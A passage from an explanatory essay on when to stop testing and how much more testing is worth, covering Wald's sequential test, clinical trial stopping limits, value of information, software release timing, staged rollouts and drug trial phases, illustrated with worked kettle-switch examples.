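Forbidding early checks would be wasteful, because sometimes the answer is clear long before the planned end. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) gave a rule for checking after every result and stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester chooses the acceptable risk of each kind of error beforehand.

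For example, a timer might be acceptable if it fails on 1% of uses and unacceptable if it fails on 5%. The maker wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting an acceptable timer and at most a 5% chance of accepting an unacceptable one. After each use, the maker updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the timer fails 5% of the time, divided by their probability if it fails 1% of the time. The ratio starts at 1. A pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and a failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5.

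The maker rejects the timer when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Any results that lead to rejection are at least 19 times as probable from a 5% timer as from a 1% timer. So if the rule rejects 95% of the unacceptable timers, it can reject at most 95%/19, or 5%, of the acceptable ones. The same argument in reverse limits the share of unacceptable timers it accepts.

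To get from 1 down to 1/19 without a failure takes

ln 19 / ln(0.99/0.95) = 2.944 / 0.0412 = 71.4,

so the maker accepts after 72 straight passes. Each failure sets the count back by ln 5 / 0.0412, or about 39 passes:

| Failures so far | Reject if the passes so far are at most | Accept when the passes reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 111 |
| 2 | 6 | 150 |
| 3 | 45 | 189 |

A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs 181 uses and allows at most four failures. Wald's test takes about 110 uses on average for a timer that fails 1% of the time and about 80 for one that fails 5% of the time. It saves time by stopping early on timers that are clearly good or clearly bad.

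Wald's test is slowest for timers in between, at a failure rate of about 2.5%, where the evidence keeps shifting between the two conclusions. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* says that manufacturers used the method for quality control in the Second World War, but that it never became common in clinical trials, possibly because it could go on for ever when the true effect is in between. In fact, the test is certain to end eventually, but it has no maximum length, and researchers who have to recruit patients and raise money need to know the longest it could take.

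### Limits for planned checks

Clinical trials usually have a maximum size and a few planned checks, and the researchers set a stricter limit for each check so that the overall false positive rate stays at 5%. Statisticians call these group-sequential designs. The simplest version uses the same limit every time. McPherson found that with ten checks, a limit of 1.07% would keep the overall rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library.

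Many researchers prefer limits that are very strict at first and relax later, a pattern named after O'Brien and Fleming. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, plans three checks with limits of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. The last limit is close to the usual 5%, so checking early raises the number of patients needed only slightly, from 546 to 560.

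The limits can also depend on what the researchers are checking for. The protocol for *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of hydroxychloroquine and other drugs schedules the first check a quarter of the way through the trial. The limit is 2.37 standard errors for signs of harm and 4.33 for signs of benefit. The lower limit for harm makes a false alarm more likely, but the researchers don't need definite proof that a drug is harmful.

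The choice of limits can decide whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applies several sets of limits to data from a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It measures the effect by a hazard ratio, the rate of worsening disease or death in one group divided by the rate in the other. Under Pocock's equal-limit rules, the ratio at the first check was 0.76, not far from the 0.70 at which the trial would have stopped as a success. By the second check it had risen to 0.88, past the limit of 0.85 for stopping because the treatment was unlikely to succeed. Under O'Brien and Fleming's rules, the second check came slightly earlier, when the ratio was 0.87. The limit was 0.88, so the trial would have continued. If the limit for success at the first check had been slightly looser, researchers could have announced a benefit that was half as large by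 the second check.

### Methods that allow stopping at any time

Group-sequential limits require researchers to plan roughly when to check. Other methods stay valid no matter how often researchers check or when they stop. Many of them are based on the idea of a series of fair bets.

Suppose the maker of the timer bets against the claim that it fails 5% of the time, starting with £1. Each pass multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95 and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is

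0.95 × 0.99/0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1,

so the bet is fair. A gambler who makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, because with a higher chance, stopping at £20 would leave the gambler with more than £1 on average. So if the stake ever reaches £20, the maker can stop and reject the claim with at most a 5% risk of error. If the timer fails more than 5% of the time, the bets are worse than fair and the risk is lower still.

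With no failures, the stake reaches £20 after 73 passes. A maker who fixed the length of the test beforehand would need only 59 passes. The extra 14 allow the maker to stop or continue at will, and possibly to recover from a failure, which would end the 59-pass test.

*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) instead has the tester divide a total error allowance among an endless series of checks. For example, the tester could allow 2.5% for the first check, 1.25% for the second, and half as much for each check after that, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The later checks become very strict. The method also requires a result to be significant repeatedly before the tester accepts it.

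### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

Statisticians disagree about whether someone who already has the results needs to know why the testing stopped. Suppose two people each test the timer 100 times and see two failures, the second on the last use. One had planned 100 uses, and the other had planned to stop at the second failure. Both want to reject the claim that the timer fails 5% of the time, so each calculates a p-value, the chance of a result at least this good if the claim is true. For the tester who planned 100 uses, this is the chance of at most two failures in 100, or 11.8%. For the other, it is the chance of at most one failure in the first 99, or 3.9%. By the usual 5% standard, only the tester who planned to stop at the second failure can reject the claim, although both have identical records.

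According to the likelihood principle, the two records are equally good evidence. If the failure probability is p, each record has probability p² × (1 − p)^98. Bayes' rule uses the data only through this likelihood, so a given prior leads to the same posterior from either record. Littlewood and Wright relied on the same fact when they counted only the total failures and passes in the reactor software's record.

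The principle looks less attractive when a tester keeps going until the result is favourable. In *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs*, Mayo (2025) discusses a researcher who continues until the average is about two standard errors from zero, which will always happen eventually, even if there is no effect. Edwards, Lindman and Savage, two psychologists and a statistician, accepted in 1963 that the data would still mean the same as if the researcher had planned that number of observations. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks this leaves out how easily the method could have produced the same conclusion by mistake. Error statisticians like her judge a result by how often the whole procedure, including its stopping rule, would mislead.

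Bayesians have a good reply, but it depends on the prior. *Blogging the likelihood principle* (2012), on Mayo's website, describes a researcher who first reaches 1.96 standard errors after 169 observations. Suppose a Bayesian gives even odds to there being no effect, and otherwise expects an effect about as large as the typical variation between single observations. The result then favours no effect by almost 2 to 1, because an effect of that size would usually have shown up much more clearly by then. The fair-bet argument also limits the chance that, when there is no effect, the odds will ever reach 20 to 1 in favour of one.

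A Bayesian who spreads the prior evenly over all possible effects has no such protection. Mayo cites Peter Armitage's 1962 point that someone with this prior who uses the same stopping rule is certain to get a 95% interval that excludes zero, even if the true effect is zero. A Bayesian can reply that this prior gives no probability to an effect of exactly zero, so it was the wrong prior for anyone who thought the effect might be exactly zero. This is correct, but many people use such priors because they seem neutral.

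Critics of error statistics argue that it makes evidence depend on the researcher's intentions. Berger and Wolpert, who defend the likelihood principle, suggest that a p-value would have to account for the chance that the researcher would have won a grant and collected more data. Mayo calls this crazy, and says that a fair test with a planned 100 observations doesn't become unfair because the researcher might have cheated if it had gone badly. She argued earlier, in *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), that what matters is a real change in the test's ability to find errors, not anyone's intentions. Her answer works well when the researcher has written down a plan and followed it. When there is no plan, nobody can say which p-value is correct, but a Bayesian can still use the data.

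Which side's concern matters more depends on who is judging the results. A maker who tests its own timer, records every use and has a sensible prior loses little by ignoring the stopping rule. Under the likelihood principle, it can keep good data from a test that ended at an unplanned moment. The stopping rule matters more to a regulator. If a hundred companies with useless improvements each check ten times at the 5% level, about 19 will have a success to report, compared with five if each checks once. A regulator with a good prior could discount these claims, but each company will argue for the prior that suits it, and limits on error rates are easier to enforce.

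The two sides agree on much of the practical advice. Andrew Backe, a philosopher of science, accepts that the likelihood principle excludes the stopping rule from the analysis of the data, but argues that the rule still affects how reliable we can expect an experiment to be. Some stopping rules are therefore unacceptable to Bayesians too when they plan a test. Both sides also want a complete record, because a tester who restarts after every failure and reports only the last run is withholding data, which would mislead Bayesians as much as anyone else.

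The FDA's draft guideline applies the same principles to Bayesian and conventional trials, including that the stopping rule be written down before the trial begins. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guide to reporting randomised trials, asks researchers to explain any early checks and their stopping rules. A company can likewise write down how many designs it will compare, when it will check the results and what will make it stop. Wald's test is convenient here because it controls both error rates and bases every decision on the likelihood ratio, which readers can interpret the same way whether or not they consider the stopping rule.

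## What one more test is worth

Wald's method shows when the evidence is strong enough, but not whether another test is worth its cost. To work that out, the maker has to compare the average outcome it can expect if it decides now with the average outcome it can expect if it sees the test result first. The difference is the value of information, and the maker should run the test only if it costs less than that.

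### Perfect information

After its 50 boils, the kettle maker gives the switch a 0.9 chance of being sound, and committing is worth 40 on average. Now suppose the maker could learn for certain which kind of switch it has. (Ronald Howard, who developed the theory in 1966, imagined buying the answer from a clairvoyant.) It would commit to a sound switch and gain 100, or hold back a bad one and lose nothing:

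0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

Perfect information is therefore worth 90 − 40 = 50.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, reach the same figure using opportunity loss, the gap between what a decision yields and what the best decision would have yielded. The average opportunity loss from committing is the expected cost worked out earlier, 0.1 × 500 = 50. Opportunity loss is often easier to estimate than profit because costs that are the same for every decision cancel out.

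No real test can be worth more than perfect information, so the kettle maker can turn down a trial that costs 60 without looking at how the trial is designed.

### A real test

Suppose a laboratory offers a test that 95% of sound switches and 20% of bad ones pass. Its value takes four steps to work out:

1. The chance that the switch is sound and passes is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The chance that it is bad and passes is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.
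2. After a pass, the chance of a bad switch is 0.02/0.875, or 2.3%. This is below the threshold of 1/6, so the maker commits. Passes contribute 0.855 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 = 75.5 to the average.
3. The chance that the switch is sound and fails is 0.045, and the chance that it is bad and fails is 0.08. After a failure, the chance of a bad switch is 0.08/0.125, or 64%, so the maker holds back and gets 0.
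4. The average with the test is 75.5, compared with 40 without it. The test is worth 35.5.

All of this value comes from the switches that fail the test. Without the test, the maker would have committed to those switches too, which would have contributed 0.045 × 100 − 0.08 × 500 = −35.5.

Suppose the switch passes, and the laboratory offers a second test with the same pass rates and independent errors. The chance that the switch is bad is now 0.0229, and committing is worth 75.5/0.875 = 86.3. The probability that the switch is sound but fails the second test is 0.9771 × 0.05 = 0.0489, and the probability that it is bad and fails is 0.0229 × 0.8 = 0.0183. Committing despite a failure would contribute 4.89 − 9.14, or about −4.3, to the expected value. Holding back after a failure avoids that loss, so the second test is worth about 4.3, an eighth of the value of the first.

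Repeating the first test on the same sample with the same instrument would be worth nothing if the laboratory were bound to get the same result, because the maker already knows that result.

### Tests that cannot change the decision

After two passes, even a third independent test is worth nothing, because if the switch failed it, the chance of a bad switch would rise only to 7.3% and the maker would still commit.

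The same is true of any test whose result could not change the decision. Suppose committing is the best option after every possible result. Some results would raise the estimated value of committing and others would lower it, but the average over all results equals the current estimate. The maker therefore gains nothing on average and still has to pay for the test.

Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, built this principle into a controller for simulated machines. The controller has a faulty program, and several corrections fit everything it has observed. It can try a way of doing the job, run a test, or use a backup that costs 8. In one case, a test cost 1 and had a 27.8% chance of a result that would cut the expected cost of the job from 8 to 3.41. The other result would have left the cost at 8. The test was therefore worth 0.278 × (8 − 3.41)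 = 1.28, slightly more than it cost. The controller ran the test and finished the job at a total cost of 4.25, without determining which correction was right.

A test's value depends on what the maker can do with the result. Finding out why the switch failed has no value if the maker can only commit to the design or hold back, and would hold back whatever the cause. It may be very valuable if the maker can also redesign the switch.

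Before paying for a test, a maker can ask its engineers which result would stop them from relying on the design. If they can't name one, the maker should skip the test unless it needs the result for another purpose, such as satisfying a regulator.

### How many more boils

The maker could also go back to boiling kettles. Suppose each boil costs 0.1, mostly because it delays the launch, and the maker will hold back if the switch fails even once. A bad switch fails once in 100 boils and a sound one once in 10,000, as before:

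| Extra boils | Value of the results | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.3 | 5 | 14.3 |
| 100 | 30.8 | 10 | 20.8 |
| 150 | 37.6 | 15 | 22.6 |
| 200 | 41.5 | 20 | 21.5 |
| 300 | 44.9 | 30 | 14.9 |
| 400 | 45.6 | 40 | 5.6 |

The best length is about 150 boils. Beyond that, another boil still adds information, but less than 0.1's worth.

Raiffa and Schlaifer show how to narrow the search without calculating every row. Perfect information is worth 50, so the maker should never pay for more than 500 boils. Once the maker calculates that 100 boils are worth 30.8, it knows that further boils can add at most 19.2, which would pay for 192 more. It can therefore ignore any plan longer than 292 boils.

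### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected result of an ideal decision-maker. Whatever a test shows, the maker can still do what it would have done without the test. Its best option after each result is therefore at least as good as its original plan, and so is the average over all results. In symbols, with k for a result, a for an option and U for its value,

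Σₖ P(k) × maxₐ U(a | k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(k) × U(a | k).

The left side assumes the maker picks the best option after each result, while the right side assumes it picks one option and keeps it whatever the result. For the laboratory's test, the left side is 75.5 + 0 = 75.5, and the right side is 75.5 − 35.5 = 40.

Others saw this before Good. Ramsey (1990) proves a version in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note he wrote in the 1920s and never published himself. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to another early version, from 1931.

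The theorem is about averages, so a free test can still do harm in a particular case. There is a 4.5% chance that the laboratory's test rejects a sound switch, in which case the maker misses a gain of 100.

In practice, the theorem's conditions often fail.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow stress that "free" means without any cost, including time and lost opportunities. Suppose the laboratory charges nothing but takes so long that a rival gets to market first. If that cuts the gain from a sound switch from 100 to below about 58, the maker would do better to commit at once.

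A test can damage the thing it tests. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. The kettle maker avoids this problem by testing samples that it won't sell, but the builder of a single spacecraft can't. If the laboratory's test ruined 7% of the sound designs that passed it, and nobody noticed, the damage would cancel the test's whole value.

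**Biased reading of results.** Skyrms points out that Good's proof assumes people will update their beliefs correctly, choose the best option afterwards and know in advance that they will. Ahmed and Salow cite 1989 work by Geanakoplos on what happens when people take a signal at face value, forget things, think wishfully or cling to their beliefs. A maker who explains away every failure gets nothing from a test, and one who trusts every pass can end up worse off than with no test. Suppose the loss from a bad switch is 5,000, so the maker should hold back for now. Committing after one pass would be worth 85.5 − 0.02 × 5,000 = −14.5 on average, so a maker who always commits after a pass would lose by accepting even a free test.

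Ahmed and Salow argue that free information can hurt even a perfect reasoner. They describe a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, which a person can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the person learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the person becomes two-thirds sure that the number is even, although it is odd. The reverse happens at every even position. If a bet on odd or even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar when it wins, the person should refuse it before looking, but after looking will always buy the losing bet.

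The natural reply is that the person could work backwards to the hand's position, since only a hand at 53 gives the range from 52 to 54. Ahmed and Salow answer that people can't tell exactly which range they have seen. Philosophers still disagree about this, but it matters little for most engineering tests, because an instrument gives a definite reading and the maker can find out how often sound and bad designs produce it.

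### Tests that are useful only together

When a bad switch would cost 5,000, the maker should commit only if the chance that the switch is bad is below 1/51, or 2.0%. Passing one laboratory test lowers that chance to 2.3%, which is still slightly too high. The maker would not commit whatever the result, so one test is worth nothing.

Two passes would bring the chance down to 0.5%. A plan to run both tests and commit only if the switch passes both is worth

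0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 81.2 − 20 = 61.2.

A maker who judged the tests one at a time would never run the first. The second test is needed only if the switch passes the first, which happens 87.5% of the time, so the plan takes 1.875 tests on average. The plan is worthwhile if each test costs less than about 32.

Hwang and Won acknowledge that their controller has this weakness, because it looks only one test ahead. The full solution is to compare whole plans, starting from the decision after the last test and working backwards, but with many possible tests there are soon too many plans to compare. A quicker check is to suppose that the next several results all point the same way and see whether they would change the decision. If they would, more testing may still be useful.

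Tests can also depend on each other because they share a cost. Suppose the loss is again 500, and the maker needs a rig that costs 37 but can then run each test for almost nothing. One test is worth 35.5, too little to justify the rig, but two together are worth 39.2, which is enough.

Hwang and Won found something similar in 24 simulated machines. When getting a machine into the right state for a test had a cost, that cost could cancel the test's benefit on a single job. Over many jobs on the same machine, the benefit could return because the controller could keep using what it had learned. Choosing tests by their value cost 3.33% less than choosing the same number at random. But a controller that gave every possible correction equal weight, ran no tests and learned only from its ordinary work did better than either.

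### A release date for software

In the kettle example, testing only informs a decision. Software testing also improves the product, because programmers repair the faults they find. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) restates a model by Goel and Okumoto for setting the release date by weighing the cost of testing against the saving from finding faults early.

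Let a be the number of faults that will eventually show up and b the rate at which testing finds each one. After T days, the expected number found is

m(T) = a × (1 − e^(−bT)).

Repairing a fault costs c₁ during testing and c₂ after release, and each day of testing costs c₃. If users eventually find every fault that the testers missed, the total cost is

C(T) = c₁ × m(T) + c₂ × (a − m(T)) + c₃ × T.

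One more day of testing finds about ab × e^(−bT) faults and saves c₂ − c₁ on each. Testing should stop when that saving equals the cost of the day:

ab × e^(−bT) × (c₂ − c₁) = c₃.

Solving for T gives

T = (1/b) × ln[ab(c₂ − c₁) / c₃].

Suppose a is 100 faults, b is 0.05 a day, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are 1, 11 and 5. Then ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃ = 5 × 10/5 = 10, and T = (ln 10)/0.05, or about 46 days. At that point ten faults remain, and testers are finding one every two days.

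| Days of testing | Faults left at release | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 37 | 568 |
| 46 | 10 | 430 |
| 60 | 5 | 450 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 607 |

The cost changes little near its lowest point, so the maker doesn't need to find the exact day to stop. Testing for two weeks too long adds only about 20. If testing cost 50 a day or more, the lowest-cost choice under the formula would be to release without any testing.

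The number of faults left at the best release date is c₃ / (b(c₂ − c₁)), which doesn't depend on how many there were at the start. A program with 200 faults needs another 14 days of testing, but the maker should still release it with ten left. The maker could therefore stop when testers find fewer than one fault every two days, rather than on a date set beforehand. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, by Dalal and Mallows, likewise gives a rule that uses the number of bugs found so far.

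The model's main weakness is that c₂ may count only the cost of repairing a fault, when the harm to users may be far greater. A maker who counts only repairs will release too early. *Software release policies with gain in reliability justifying the costs* describes a later model that adds the risk cost of failures. If each fault left in the example program also does 90 of damage, c₂ becomes 101 and the best release date moves to day 92, with one fault left. Like other rules for when to stop testing, the model also doesn't determine whether the program is good enough to release.

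### Stopping by the rate of faults

Testers of neural networks face a similar choice. To test a network that classifies images, someone has to label each image correctly by hand, which takes time. *AdaStop*, the stopping method mentioned earlier, starts with the images the network classifies with the lowest confidence, where mistakes are most common. It stops testing when the share of recent images that revealed a fault falls below a break-even rate. If finding one fault is worth labeling 20 images, that rate is 5%.

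Its developers tried it on three sets of images and four types of network. It found between 65% and 84% of the faults with between 9% and 31% of the labels. On one network, with 10,000 images and 1,196 faults, they compared several rules, counting 20 for each fault found and subtracting 1 for each label:

| Rule for stopping | Share of images labelled | Share of faults found | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
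| *AdaStop*'s default | 23.5% | 79.0% | 16,552 |
| 50 correct answers in a row | 32.9% | 90.1% | 18,272 |
| 100 correct answers in a row | 56.1% | 98.8% | 18,015 |
| Label everything | 100% | 100% | 13,920 |

The default does better than labelling everything, but worse than the simpler rule of stopping after 50 correct answers in a row. The default stopped about 940 images before the simpler rule did, and those images contained 133 faults. This 14% fault rate is nearly three times the break-even rate, so the default stopped much too early by its own standard.

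This is probably because the default estimates the fault rate from only the last 20 images. The estimate can fall below 1 in 20 only if none of the 20 revealed a fault, so the default in effect stops after 20 correct answers in a row. When the true fault rate is 10%, any given 20 images have a 12% chance of containing no faults, and such a run has many chances to occur. With a window of ten images, the method stopped after finding only 30% of the faults. When the developers put the images in random order, the fault rate stayed near 12% throughout, which would have justified labelling all the images, but the method stopped after about 1%.

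The break-even rule is sound if the fault rate keeps falling, but the tester needs enough results to estimate that rate. The developers tested the method only on images, and they warn that the fault rate may not fall steadily if some faults occur where the network is confident.

### When the numbers are guesses

The obvious objection to all these calculations is that they rest on guesses. The kettle maker doesn't really know that the chance of a bad switch is 0.1 or that it would lose 500. We can see how much this matters by changing both numbers and recalculating the value of the laboratory's test:

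| Chance of a bad switch | Loss of 250 | Loss of 500 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 15.3 | 35.3 | 70.3 |
| 10% | 15.5 | 35.5 | 65.5 | 45.5 |
| 20% | 36 | 56 | 36 | 0 |
| 30% | 51.5 | 36.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

The test's value varies from 0 to 70, so the figure of 35.5 is not precise, but the maker only has to decide whether to buy the test. If it costs 5, it is worth buying in 14 of the 16 cases. In the other two, one pass would not justify committing, but two would, so the maker should consider a plan with two tests. If it costs 30, it is worth buying in only ten cases, and better estimates would be useful.

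It's often easier to find which guesses about the chance of a bad switch would change the decision. With a loss of 500 and a price of 5, the test is worth buying whenever that chance is between 2.5% and 46%. These limits are Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds. The maker should commit without the test below 2.5% and hold back without it above 46%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 30% can still agree to run the test.

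One more test is worth most when the maker is close to undecided. With a loss of 500, its value peaks at 62.5 when the chance of a bad switch is 1/6. If the chance is very small or very large, the result is unlikely to change the decision.

Some people prefer to give a range of probabilities rather than a single one. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) considers decision theories for such people. Some of these theories allow them to refuse free evidence, and some require it. The paper favors those that only allow it. The kettle maker can avoid this puzzle if the test is worth its price at every probability in the range.

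Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that people who avoid such guesses make arbitrary decisions instead. They complain that statisticians treat the numbers .05 and .95 with the "superstitious awe that is usually reserved for the number 13". This is a fair criticism of a maker who always tests to 95% confidence, because that habit implies an unexamined view about losses. Still, Raiffa and Schlaifer would use formal methods only in the parts of a decision where the maker expects them to be worth the trouble.

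The test's pass rates are guesses too, and they can matter more than the prior. If 50% of bad switches pass instead of 20%, the first test is worth 20.5 instead of 35.5. When the loss is 5,000, the two-test plan is worth 61.2 if 20% of bad switches pass each test, but only about 1 if 40% do. The maker can measure this rate by sending the laboratory some switches it knows are bad, which may be a better use of money than arguing about the prior.

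## Committing in stages

So far the kettle maker has had to choose between selling the kettle everywhere and not selling it at all. It could also sell to a few customers first and expand sales only if the results stay good. Committing in stages is useful only if the maker can still change course after the first stage.

### Why irreversible decisions need stronger evidence

Suppose a firm can build a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever, at no further cost. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth

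−1,600 + 200 + 200/0.1 = 600.

That looks like a good reason to build. But a firm that waits a year, and then builds only if the price has risen, can expect

½ × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/0.1) = 773.

The example is in the lecture notes *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets*, and its figures come from a 1994 book by the economists Dixit and Pindyck. They call the difference, 173, the value of the option to postpone.

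The firm should wait only because it can't undo the investment. If it could sell the factory back for 1,600 as soon as the price fell, building now would be worth about 827, and waiting would be a mistake. The prices and their odds are the same in both cases, so evidence that justifies a reversible investment may not justify an irreversible one.

Environmental economists had reached this conclusion twenty years earlier. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Arrow and Fisher published a similar analysis in the same year. Planners usually replaced the uncertain future benefits with their averages and compared those, which leads them to choose the irreversible option too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the environmental and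 financial versions are mathematically the same. Write θ for whatever is still unknown, B(0, θ) for the later benefit of keeping the forest and B(1, θ) for that of having the road. The option value is then

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]},

where E means the average over θ. This is the value of learning θ before choosing, so by Good's theorem it can't be negative.

Fisher points out, however, that postponing has value only if the planner will learn something by waiting and can still act on it. A planner who expects no new evidence about the forest gains nothing from a year's delay, and neither does a firm whose rival will take the site in the meantime.

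Waiting also has costs. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that a firm should invest only when deferring would cost more than the information it would gain is worth. If the factory's first widget sold for 400 instead of 200, building now would be worth 800, and the firm should build even though it couldn't undo the investment. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote them in reply to a critic who had mistaken the option value for the whole case for preservation.

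### Learning that requires a start

The widget firm learns next year's price whether or not it builds, but the kettle maker learns nothing by leaving its kettles in a warehouse. Pindyck makes a similar distinction in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*. The prices of labour and materials change whatever a firm does, but the firm discovers how much work a project will need only by doing it.

The case for starting a project is stronger when only a start can provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann accept this and give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. They add that much depends on how large a start is needed. A few wells may be enough, in which case the need for information doesn't justify developing the whole field. They also think people often overstate the need to start. For example, biologists can study a forest's plants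 without anyone building a road through it.

Committing in stages is hardest when even the smallest informative step is irreversible. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier uses the release of genetically modified organisms to show that the usual argument for waiting can then fail, because waiting no longer provides any information. The release may still be unsafe, and nobody can undo it after seeing the result, so the first step has to be worth its full risk.

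### A pilot for the kettle

The kettle maker still gives the switch a 0.1 chance of being bad, with a gain of 100 from a sound switch and a loss of 500 from a bad one. Committing at once is worth 40. Suppose it can run a pilot at 5% of the stakes, so that a bad switch caught in the pilot costs 25 instead of 500. The pilot exposes 80% of bad designs and never raises a false alarm. If nothing goes wrong, the maker widens sales to everyone:

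- With probability 0.9 the switch is sound, and the maker gains 100.
- With probability 0.08 it is bad and the pilot exposes it, and the maker loses 25.
- With probability 0.02 it is bad and gets through the pilot, and the maker loses 500.

The average is 90 − 2 − 10 = 78, nearly double the value of committing at once.

The pilot also lets the maker start with weaker evidence. It cuts the average loss from a bad switch to 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 500 = 120, so the maker can start as long as the chance of a bad switch is below 100/220, or about 45%. The limit for committing all at once was 1/6, or about 17%.

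Now suppose that any failure costs the full 500, even in the pilot. Perhaps one kitchen fire would be in every newspaper and ruin the brand. The average is then

0.9 × 100 − 0.08 × 500 − 0.02 × 500 = 40,

exactly what it was without the pilot. The pilot still exposes 80% of bad designs, but by then the maker has already suffered the loss it wanted to avoid.

In general, the pilot adds

(chance of a bad design) × (share exposed) × (full loss − loss in the pilot).

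The first case gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 475 = 38. Here is the expected result for other pilots:

| Share of bad designs exposed | Failure in the pilot costs 25 | Costs 250 | Costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78 | 60 | 40 |
| 40% | 59 | 50 | 40 |
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A pilot can therefore look cautious and achieve nothing if it exposes no faults or doesn't limit the damage. Selling to only 5% of customers doesn't guarantee that a pilot will expose faults or limit the damage. The figures also leave out delay, which can cancel the value of a pilot, as it can for a free test.

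When a public failure costs the full 500, the maker should look for faults in private. The laboratory test from the previous section would raise the average to 75.5, before subtracting the price of the test, because a switch that fails in a laboratory harms no customers.

### Software updates and drug trials

Software companies often send an update to 1% of users, then perhaps 10%, then everyone. At each stage they compare crashes, errors and speed between users on the new version and users on the old one. If a figure passes a limit the engineers chose beforehand, an automatic system can stop the release and restore the old version. The engineer on duty can usually do the same without asking a manager.

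This comes close to the kettle pilot at its best, because most faults harm only the users who have the update, and the company can withdraw it within minutes. But restoring the old version doesn't bring back files that the new one deleted. A small first stage also misses rare faults. If a million people use the program and the first 10,000 have no trouble, a fault could still affect 300 of the million, by the rule of three.

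Drug trials grow more slowly. Sizes vary a lot, but these are typical:

| Phase | People taking the drug | What researchers mainly watch | Side effects that a clean record rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Safety and dose | Those affecting over 6% of people |
| 2 | 300 | Signs of benefit, common side effects | Over 1% |
| 3 | 3,000 | Benefit compared with a placebo or existing treatment | Over 0.1% |
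| 4 (after approval) | Many thousands | Rare and slow harms | Rarer still |

A death or serious reaction that the drug may have caused can halt a trial at any phase, as can results that cross the statistical limits set for planned checks. A doctor can take one patient off the drug, and the company can end the trial. In larger trials, an independent committee can recommend stopping. It sees the results for each treatment group, which the company and the doctors do not. Ethics committees can withdraw their approval, and a regulator such as the FDA can order a stop.

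The two systems differ most in what happens if nobody acts. Many software releases keep expanding to more users unless an alarm goes off. A drug trial stops at the end of its phase, and the company must plan the next one and have it approved. The software default is reasonable when failures are quick, visible and easy to undo. Otherwise, teams that rely on it are taking a lack of evidence as a sign that the release is safe.

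### How fast to widen

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how much confidence in self-driving vehicles a month without accidents should give, and how many more vehicles that month justifies deploying. The paper starts from one belief that an assessor can defend, a probability P that the driving system has no fault that could cause an accident. It assumes the worst about everything else, as in the conservative Bayesian inference described earlier.

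Suppose the vehicles have made T trips without an accident, and that a faulty system has one with probability p on each trip. The chance that the next k × T trips are also free of accidents is

[P + (1 − P) × (1 − p)^((k+1)T)] / [P + (1 − P) × (1 − p)^T].

The assessor uses the value of p that makes this lowest. For rare accidents, the result then depends only on P and k. If P is 0.92 and k is 5, the result is 95%. So however far the vehicles have driven without an accident, the assessor can be 95% confident that they will drive five times as far again without one. Bishop and colleagues call this future period the confidence horizon.

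Five times as much driving is not five times as long if the fleet is growing. When vehicles join at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the past:

| Future driving as a multiple of past driving | Future time as a multiple of past time, with a steadily growing fleet | P needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.93 |
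| 5 | 1.45 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. These 120 vehicle-months support another 600, a horizon of ten years for the same five vehicles. If the maker then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. The horizon recovers as the larger fleet builds up its own record, but until then the maker has less time to notice a problem.

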